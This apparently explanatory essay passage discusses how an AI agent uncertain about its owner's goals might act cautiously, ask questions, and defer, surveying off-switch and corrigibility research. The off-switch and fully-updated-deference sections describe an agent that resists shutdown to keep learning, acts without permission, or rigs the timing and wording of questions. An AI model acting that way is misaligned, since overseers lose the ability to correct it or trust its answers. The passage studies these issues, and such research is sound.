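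The heating agent is in Christiano's hopeless situation until somebody provides a judge, because being careful to avoid mistakes won't tell it whether the owner meant A or B. Conservatism is useful here because the agent only has to recognise where it is unclear how to extend the concept, and doesn't have to extend it correctly.

### Requiring every part of an idea to look good

An agent could also apply the agreement rule to its own thoughts. One proposal concerns machines that work roughly as some neuroscientists think the brain does, by assembling each plan from smaller ideas and predicting a reward for each one. "Run the furnace" might combine "the air gets warmer", which predicts a high reward, with "people sit in a draught", which predicts a low one. The designers decide how to combine the predictions:

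- If they take the highest, the machine likes a plan that any of its ideas supports, as an agent with a free choice of translation does.
- If they take the mean, the machine averages.
- If they take the lowest, any idea can block a plan.

The proposal recommends judging each plan by its lowest score across the translations, with doing nothing always acceptable. A machine that then picks the plan with the highest such score is using maximin, while one that accepts every plan scoring above doing nothing is using the agreement rule.

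The proposal distinguishes this kind of conflict from confusion, in which two trusted ideas make contradictory predictions about the same facts. Confusion might be a sign that the machine is changing models, so it could be a useful warning. It is less clear what to do about it, since the cause might be something unimportant, such as a misunderstanding about how proteins move.

This method needs no explicit list of candidates, because the disagreement shows up in the machine's ordinary evaluations. But someone has to decide how bad a prediction must be to block a plan. Too strict a threshold leaves the machine unable to do anything, while too lenient a threshold misses real conflicts. The conflicts may also disappear with use. According to a speculation in the proposal, when people hold a good idea and a bad idea in mind together, their feelings about the two move closer. For example, picturing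 Hitler being kind to his dog may make you think slightly better of Hitler or slightly worse of dog lovers. A machine that learned this way might gradually stop rating draughts as bad because it so often considered them together with warm air.

### Could a cautious translator settle every case?

An agent that relies on agreement needs to know which new cases are safe. Researchers who want to extract human concepts from an unfamiliar model have asked whether a program could identify such cases automatically. The program would learn from *easy* cases, which people can judge with certainty, and then answer a yes-or-no question about harder ones. It may wrongly answer "no" but should never wrongly answer "yes". To be useful, it must also correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

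These requirements seem modest, but there is an argument that they lead to an implausible conclusion:

1. People label the easy cases, and the program learns a translator from them.
2. The translator correctly answers "yes" in at least one new case.
3. We add this case to the easy set. Every label in the set is still correct.
4. The program learns another translator from the larger set, which settles at least one more case.
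5. We repeat this until there are no cases left.

A limited set of plain facts would then determine how to extend a concept to situations nobody has imagined. This seems wrong because such extensions depend on what people want the concept for. Suppose the organisers of a paragliding event separate licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and an experienced foreign pilot arrives without a local licence. They can easily decide how to treat the newcomer, but they do it by thinking about why they wanted the distinction. Or suppose a surgical machine could turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To treat the two cases differently, a translator needs to know what we value in dogs and in diamonds, and the easy cases don't include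 that information. So it seems that either somebody built the values in or no such translator is possible.

The argument is informal, and several of its steps are open to doubt. Settling one more case each time doesn't guarantee that the process ever settles them all. A program that classifies essays could make endless progress by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end of each essay, without ever dealing with a new topic. Small errors would also accumulate. If each translator is only 99% reliable, the program soon learns from its own mistakes. Critics add that repetition can't produce information that wasn't in the original labels. Defenders reply that each round may work out more of what those labels already imply.

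Candidate translations show more exactly where the argument fails. Suppose A and B both fit all the easy cases, and the new case is a cool room in which radiant heat keeps people warm. The answer is "yes" under B and "no" under A. A translator that must never wrongly answer "yes", and can't tell which candidate is right, has to answer "no". It can safely answer "yes" only where that is the answer under both candidates. Adding such a case to the easy set rules out neither candidate, so the next translator faces the same disagreements. The process therefore stops where the candidates disagree, and the assumption that it can always settle one more case is false.

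One objection is that the same reasoning would make all learning impossible, since somebody who labels photographs of cats and dogs might always have had some other distinction in mind. People and programs still learn such concepts well enough because they start with assumptions about which concepts are natural, and these rule out most of the candidates before learning begins. The assumptions are usually harmless for cats and dogs, but for "warm" or "healthy" they may include a decision about what matters.

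Another reply is that the translator doesn't have to settle every case. It could answer the easy cases and the hard ones that have a clear answer, and answer "ambiguous" for the rest. A planner could then aim for situations where the answer is a definite "yes". If we want to be sure that nobody is burning in a volcano, the planner can avoid arrangements of molecules that may or may not be people, so the translator doesn't need to classify every possible arrangement. Similarly, the heating agent can keep both the air and the people warm, so it never has to find out which of the two "warm" refers to.

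Defenders of the original argument respond that knowing when to answer "ambiguous" also requires knowledge of our values. The translator would have to flag the mirror-image dog but need not flag a dog that has merely turned around. This requires less than knowing the right answer, because a list of candidate translations is enough if two of them disagree about the dog. But the list has to include a candidate on which being healthy means being able to live on the food that exists. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have no reason to include that candidate, and a program that learned only from that person's labels would have no basis for including it either.

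The heating agent's list could have the same gap. If the owner was thinking of the pipes, only draught-proofing is better than doing nothing, and an agent with that goal on its list would permit only draught-proofing. An agent that knows only A and B may choose gentle heating, which is better than the default under both, and the pipes will freeze.

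## Asking a human which translation was meant

So far the agent has chosen its plan without asking the owner, who could say in one sentence whether "warm" meant the air, the people or the pipes. But questions take up the owner's time, and the owner may misunderstand them, so the agent needs a way to work out how much an answer is worth.

### The value of an answer

Suppose that either A or B is right and that the owner always answers correctly. The agent will then run the furnace if the answer is A, which scores 10, and the panels if the answer is B, which scores 6. The price it would pay for the answer depends on its rule:

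| Rule | Without asking | With the answer | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | mean of 3 (gentle heating) | mean of 8 | 5 |
| Maximin | worst case of 2 (draught-proofing) | worst case of 6 | 4 |
| Minimax regret | largest regret of 5 (gentle heating) | no regret | 5 |

If the maximin agent could use the lottery that guarantees 17/7, it would pay only 25/7, or about 3.57.

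For an averaging agent, the value of a correct answer is

$$\sum_i w_i \max_p U_i(p) \;-\; \max_p \sum_i w_i\, U_i(p).$$

The value of the answer is never negative, because the agent can always ignore it. It is zero only if a single plan is best under every candidate with any weight. A good compromise also makes the answer less valuable. If the agent had a plan that scored 9 under A and 5 under B, it could get a mean of 7 without asking, and the answer would be worth only 1.

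If the owner's reply is right 80% of the time, the agent expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 from the furnace after hearing "A" and 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 from the panels after hearing "B". The average is 5.4, so the reply is worth 2.4. A reply that is right less than about 58% of the time is worth nothing, because gentle heating then has the highest mean whatever the owner says.

Fallible replies are harder for a maximin agent to use. If it commits in advance to doing what the reply suggests, it expects 7.2 under A and 3.6 under B, so its worst case improves from 2 to 3.6. But if it reconsiders after hearing the reply, both candidates are still possible, so it draught-proofs the windows as before. An agent that foresees this would give up nothing to get the reply.

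These figures are for one evening. An answer that stays valid for a winter of 100 evenings is worth 500 to the averaging agent, so the agent should ask early. The figures also depend on the units. Tripling column B raises the answer's value from 5 to 7, which might make the agent interrupt the owner when it otherwise wouldn't.

### Covering both possibilities

Armstrong (2020), in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, gives an example of how an agent can sometimes avoid asking. The agent has learned to go through a maze to a red door, which was the only red object in that maze. In its new maze, the only door is blue and the only red object is a window. Its goal might have been to reach a door or something red, so it should visit both the door and the window, in an order that depends on the layout and on which goal is more likely.

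In training, the episode ended whenever the agent reached the door, so the agent can't tell whether it was rewarded for arriving or for each turn spent there. Armstrong thinks the second is less likely. But if the episode continues after the agent has visited both places, only the second possibility still matters. Since the agent can't be in both places at once, it should then either stay permanently at the one more likely to be the goal or give up some reward to ask a human which was meant.

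How much reward the agent should give up to ask depends on how likely each translation is. Suppose there are 100 turns left and each is worth 1 if the agent is in the right place. If the door and the window are equally likely, the agent expects 50 without asking and 100 with a correct answer. If the door is 90% likely, the agent expects 90 without asking, so a correct answer adds only 10. At the start, when a short detour would satisfy both of the simpler goals, an answer would have saved the agent only a few steps.

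### Choosing the question

A goal may involve hundreds of unknown numbers, and the agent can't ask about all of them. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used minimax regret to choose the questions. Their agent knows only an upper and a lower limit for the reward of each action in each state. It finds the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest, then asks whether one of the rewards is above the midpoint of its range. People find it easier to answer such yes-or-no questions than to supply a number.

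One study compared two ways of picking which reward to ask about. The first always picks the reward with the widest range of possible values. The second also considers how often that reward would be collected by the current plan or by the rival plan that could beat it by the most. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the second method found a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100 on average. It never asked about most of the rewards, and 68% of the original uncertainty remained at the end. The widest-range method left only 16% of the uncertainty, but its plans improved more slowly.

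In one test, an agent had to share computing resources between two servers. The better method asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of states and actions. A program that knew the true rewards answered every question, so the tests don't show how the method copes with human mistakes.

The agent can also use minimax regret to decide when to stop asking. If the plan's largest regret is 5, no series of answers can lead to a plan that is more than 5 better. Once the largest regret is smaller than the utility lost by asking another question, the agent should act.

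An agent can also ask the question it expects to learn most from. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) builds on the work in which robots avoided lava by planning for the worst of several goals. Its agent shows a person five possible reward functions and asks which would work best in a given grid world. It chooses the five that maximise the expected *information gain*, the reduction in its uncertainty about the true function. Meanwhile, it plans cautiously by preferring routes whose reward varies little across the functions it still considers possible.

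Asking the same question about several worlds worked much better than asking many questions about one. With a single world, the agent came close to the best behaviour after about 50 questions but never found the true function. With ten worlds, it found the function after one question, though the person had to answer it ten times, once for each world. When Liampas asked for one answer to cover all the worlds, the method failed.

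The cautious planning protected the agent while it learned. When the agent encountered features it had not met before, the rewards along its routes varied about half as much as those along the routes of a planner that ignored risk. But the cautious agent sometimes stayed near its starting point and ignored the goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". Here too, a program simulated the answers, and Liampas points out that real people would find it hard to judge a reward function from its numbers.

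An agent that chooses questions by information gain can ask pointless ones. Suppose it knows that the owner meant B but not whether B refers to warm hands or warm feet. If every plan scores the same for both, the answer would remove all its remaining uncertainty without changing what it does. Regan and Boutilier's method would never select this question, because it counts only uncertainty that affects the choice of plan.

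### How to put the question

The form of a question affects how often people answer it correctly. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding et al., 2026) studied this in software that writes a program from a few examples. Suppose Alice supplies a photo in which she has blurred every face except her own. The program she wants might blur everyone but Alice, everyone who isn't smiling, or everyone who isn't blonde, since all of these fit the example. The paper's tool, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo in which the possible programs would give different results, and asks which faces should stay clear. The options include "Only Alice" and "None of the above".

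Each question consists of a situation and several possible results. A question is valid only if every candidate program fits exactly one of the results. Among the valid questions, the tool looks for one with a high value of

$$\text{DP}(Q) - \lambda\, C(Q).$$

Here $\text{DP}(Q)$ is the share of candidates that even the least helpful answer would eliminate, $C(Q)$ measures how complicated the question is, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of simplicity. (In practice, the tool chooses the situation first and the results afterwards, because searching for both together would take too long.)

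With simulated correct answers, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks, while earlier methods found it in about 76% to 86% of the tasks they attempted. In a trial with 18 computer science students, 88.5% of the answers to its multiple-choice questions were correct, compared with 64.1% when the students had to work out the right result for an example themselves. For the heating agent, a reply that is right 88.5% of the time would be worth about 3.5 in the warm room, and one that is right 64.1% of the time would be worth about 0.35.

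A similar question for the owner would be, "If the air were cool one evening but everybody felt comfortable, would that be warm enough?" The owner can answer this without thinking about what "warm" means.

### Learning by watching

The agent might learn the answer without asking, but only from behaviour that would have differed under another candidate translation. An owner who turns on an ordinary radiator warms both the air and the people, so the agent can't learn from this which one mattered.

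Even informative behaviour can fail to correct an agent that reads it too literally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks, where the robot doesn't know which shape the person wants. At one point, a block at the side suits either shape, but a block on top suits only the second. The robot assumes that the person chooses at random among the moves that suit their goal. If it gives the first shape a probability of $b$, seeing the person place a block at the side raises that probability to $2b/(1+b)$.

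If $b$ was below one third, the new probability is still below one half, so the robot completes the second shape. A block on top would only have made it more confident in the second shape. The person therefore cannot get the first shape, even though the robot began with only a moderate preference for the second.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that people choose their actions partly to inform it. The robot can then infer that a block at the side means the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have put a block on top, which could mean nothing else. This works in one step when each goal has an action that distinguishes it from the others. They argue that such a robot responds better to people even if its assumption about them is wrong, but their evidence comes from a small block-building task.

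### Acting where candidates agree and deferring elsewhere

An agent can also combine asking with the agreement rule. It uses gentle heating tonight, because that is better than doing nothing under both A and B, and asks the owner which of the two to pursue. When the reply arrives, it switches to the furnace or the panels. Each evening of waiting leaves the owner 5 worse off than the best plan would. If the agent's only options were the furnace and the panels, it would leave the heating off and wait.

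Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, developed a rule of this kind for an agent that is unsure how its world works and which actions it will receive rewards for. The agent has a *mentor*, who may be a person or a program that people already trust. At each step:

1. It ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share $\beta$ of its beliefs, such as 95%.
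2. It finds the policy with the best worst case across those models. The value of that worst case is $Y$.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value $X$ that the mentor would achieve.
4. It lets the mentor choose the action if $X$ exceeds $Y$ by more than a random positive amount, or if $Y$ is zero. Otherwise it acts on its own policy.

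Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause something that has never happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action that causes it. This covers events that the designers can't describe, as long as the agent's models are complex enough to detect them. For an event $E$, the probability that the agent respects the precedent in this way for its whole lifetime is at least

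$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the weight the agent initially gives the true world model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero for ever, and $c_E$ is the weight of that model divided by the weight of the true one. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.1 and $c_E$ is 0.01, $\beta$ must be 0.9999 to guarantee a probability of 90%.

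This second model resembles candidate N, which treated any use of unfamiliar equipment as harmful and paralysed the maximin agent. In Cohen and Hutter's design, a model like this doesn't stop the agent from deferring to its mentor, because the agent doesn't decide whether to defer by the worst-case calculation. If every action has a worst case of zero, the agent lets the mentor choose.

Computing the beliefs of the agent in this design is intractable in general, and the performance results cover only the long run. The true world has to be among the agent's models, and the mentor must be someone who wouldn't cause a catastrophe. The agent also observes its rewards, so experience gradually corrects its models, but the heating agent gets no such evidence about whether A or B is right. It would depend entirely on what the owner says and does.

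### The off-switch game

Anyone the agent asks can also refuse to let it act. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would choose to leave that possibility open. In its model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is $U$. The human knows $U$ but the robot doesn't. The robot can act without permission, for example by disabling its off switch, and get $U$. It can switch itself off and get 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

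A rational human allows the action only if $U$ is at least 0. Compared with the better of its other two options, the robot therefore gains the following from waiting:

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

An agent gains by waiting for permission whenever it thinks an action might be good and might be bad. Suppose the heating agent's only plan is to run the furnace. Running it without permission has a mean utility of 2. Waiting for permission raises the mean to 5, a gain of 3, because the owner will refuse if translation B is right.

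Waiting for permission gains nothing in the case of gentle heating, because the owner has no reason to refuse it under either candidate. An agent that acts only where its candidates agree therefore has no incentive to keep its off switch, and even a small disadvantage to waiting would make it act without permission.

The robot waits because the human's decision depends on $U$. If it treated a press of the switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting would never be better than the best of its other options. The same can happen with a human who makes mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

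$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\, P(C).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the human allows the action, and $\dot\pi$ is how quickly that probability rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions follow $U$ closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's goal is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

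In the warm room, we can calculate how reliable the owner must be. Suppose the owner makes the right decision about the furnace with probability $q$, whichever candidate is right. The agent will wait only if $q$ is above a threshold that depends on the weight it gives A:

| Weight on A | Owner must be right more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% of the time |
| 80% | 87% |
| 95% | 96.9% |
| 99% | 99.4% |

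An agent that is certain of A will wait only for an owner who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly shows that a robot dealing with a fallible human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

Designers could keep the agent uncertain on purpose, but then it would make less use of what it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot serving customers with different preferences and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

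The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files, and an assistant has obtained code for doing it. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for:

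| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which code it has, so they let it run the code only on the new system, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant waits only when it has new code and runs old code without permission, since old code can't do much harm. The best strategy therefore involves acting without permission even though the person is perfectly rational.

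Garber and colleagues also proved that an assistant that observes everything the person observes never needs to wait. When neither observes everything the other does, giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less often. These results assume that waiting itself has no downside and that there is only one decision to make.

### Fully updated deference

Both the threshold table and Garber and colleagues' proof suggest that deference disappears as the agent learns. AI alignment researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*, and the argument goes as follows:

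1. The agent lets people switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't.
2. If people act on this knowledge, the agent can learn it by watching and asking them.
3. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer needs them. If it is also more capable than they are, it can pursue the goal better without their interference.
4. An agent that foresees this will resist being switched off now, so that it can learn first and act afterwards.

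Suppose the owner could run the heating without the agent. The owner knows which translation they meant but uses the equipment less well, so they would score 6 if A is right and 4 if B is. That averages 5, more than the 3 the agent gets from gentle heating, so an agent that couldn't learn which translation was meant would let the owner switch it off. But if the agent could use gentle heating for one evening in ten while it learned the right translation, then follow that translation for the other nine, it would average 7.5 and choose to stay on.

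Making the agent permanently uncertain doesn't help, because it will then pursue a fixed blend of the candidate translations and have no reason to defer to a human. If people's actions are uninformative because they suit every candidate equally well, a capable agent can probably find a plan that suits every candidate even better.

The argument is most worrying when the right goal isn't on the agent's list. Suppose the owner was thinking of the pipes, but the agent considers only A and B. The owner keeps turning off the heating and sealing the windows, a plan that scores 2 under both goals and is best under neither. The agent will conclude that the owner is bad at choosing plans, so the owner's corrections make it less willing to defer.

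One reply is that the argument combines two separate problems. If the right goal is on the list and the agent reasons correctly, then when it expects to do better than people would after switching it off, it is right, and switching it off would be bad by the people's own standards. If it is mistaken, the cause is a missing goal or faulty reasoning, which might come from a bug or a training process that favours effective action over true beliefs. On this view, the use of uncertainty is not to blame.

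People who find the argument important can accept most of this. They wanted an agent that would accept correction even if its designers had made a mistake about how it should learn human goals. Uncertainty about those goals doesn't ensure this, because the agent's behaviour still depends on what it ends up learning. For it to learn the right goals, somebody has to specify how people's actions relate to what they want, including all the mistakes people make, and this may be the hardest part of the problem. It also seems odd to give such a learning procedure to a powerful agent immediately, when we could first run it and examine the goals it learns.

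Some researchers doubt that uncertainty about goals is a solution, but don't consider fully updated deference a strong reason for that doubt. If an agent had a good range of possible goals and reasoned well about them, they would be happy for it to maximise expected utility, even if it refused correction and stopped people from switching it off, because it would have the right goal. They question whether anyone can write down such a range of goals, and whether a practical system could reason about it properly. A household robot would only need to know enough to keep the house reasonably clean, not the ideal cleaning schedule.

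The disagreement is therefore mostly about what we want uncertainty to do. Uncertainty gives an agent good reasons to ask questions while it still has something to learn, but it doesn't protect against a badly chosen list of candidates, for the reason the argument gives. It may still be useful for a long time if agents have a lot to learn, or if our understanding of human behaviour improves as fast as the agents do.

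Designers could also require deference directly. The agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has several goals in strict order of priority, and obeying people ranks above its ordinary task. It keeps deferring even when it becomes certain about what people want, but a person can give it a harmful order. The paper also proves that accepting correction and being beneficial overall are logically independent, so an agent can have either one without the other. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Milli and colleagues with showing that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys.

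### When the owner has no answer

The value of an answer is easy to calculate if the owner meant A or B. But an owner who never noticed that air temperature and comfort don't always match may have meant neither, and would then be choosing a goal when asked. The answer still helps the agent by giving it a definite goal. However, the owner might choose A on a frosty morning and B after an evening in a draught. An agent that judges the results by whichever goal it receives would prefer to ask on the frosty morning, because it can score 10 under A and only 6 under B. This is a form of rigging, and designers can prevent it by fixing the time of the question in advance.

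*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related criticism of agents that try to learn a person's utility function. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some human values have no common measure. If he was right, a person may have no utility function to learn. An agent that is uncertain only about which function someone has doesn't allow for their having none, so it could ask sensible questions, get honest answers and still end up with a goal that nobody holds.

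### Which model to ask in

The agent also has to phrase its question in terms of one model or the other. In the old model, the question is "Do you want the room to be warm?" The owner will say yes under either candidate translation, so the answer doesn't distinguish them. In the new model, the question is "Do you care about the air or about how people feel?" The owner can answer only after understanding that warm air and people feeling warm don't always go together.

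The choice takes a minute to explain in the warm room example, but the designers of the diamond machine would first have to learn about neutrons. They had no opinion about carbon-14 beforehand, so their decision may depend on how the machine explains it. A model that an advanced agent develops for itself may have no short explanation.

Describing an imaginary evening, as in the question modelled on Socrates, avoids some of this difficulty because it refers only to things that both models include, but it works only for differences that people can picture. In the example of the two identical rooms, the owner might say "I meant room *a*", which doesn't help because the agent has lost track of which room that was. Pointing at the room would work if the owner can tell the two apart.

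### Attention and wording

A person can answer one question about heating quickly, but an agent that changes models often, or manages thousands of houses, could easily ask more questions than people can answer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats when to use limited human attention as a separate problem, and doesn't try to infer what the person wants. A simple policy for the heating agent is to ask only when the expected gain outweighs the interruption, starting with whatever affects the most evenings. Answers from other owners can also supply initial weights, which makes some questions unnecessary. But the expected gain depends on the agent's own weights on the candidate translations, so an overconfident agent will underestimate the gain and ask too little.

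People also answer differently depending on the wording. "Shall I keep the air at 21 degrees, as you asked?" assumes that the owner asked for a particular air temperature, and a busy owner may just agree. An agent that benefits from one answer has a reason to word the question this way, so it is safer for someone else to write the question or for the agent to choose it by a fixed rule, such as the one in Socrates.

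The list of options can also mislead. If the agent offers only "the air" and "the people", an owner worried about the pipes will pick the closer of the two, and the agent will become more confident in a goal the owner never had. Adding "none of these" lets the owner object, but an agent that gives all its weight to A and B cannot interpret that answer, since neither candidate allows for it. The designers need to reserve some weight for goals not on the list and specify what the agent does when the owner chooses "none of these", such as returning to the default until somebody adds the missing candidate.
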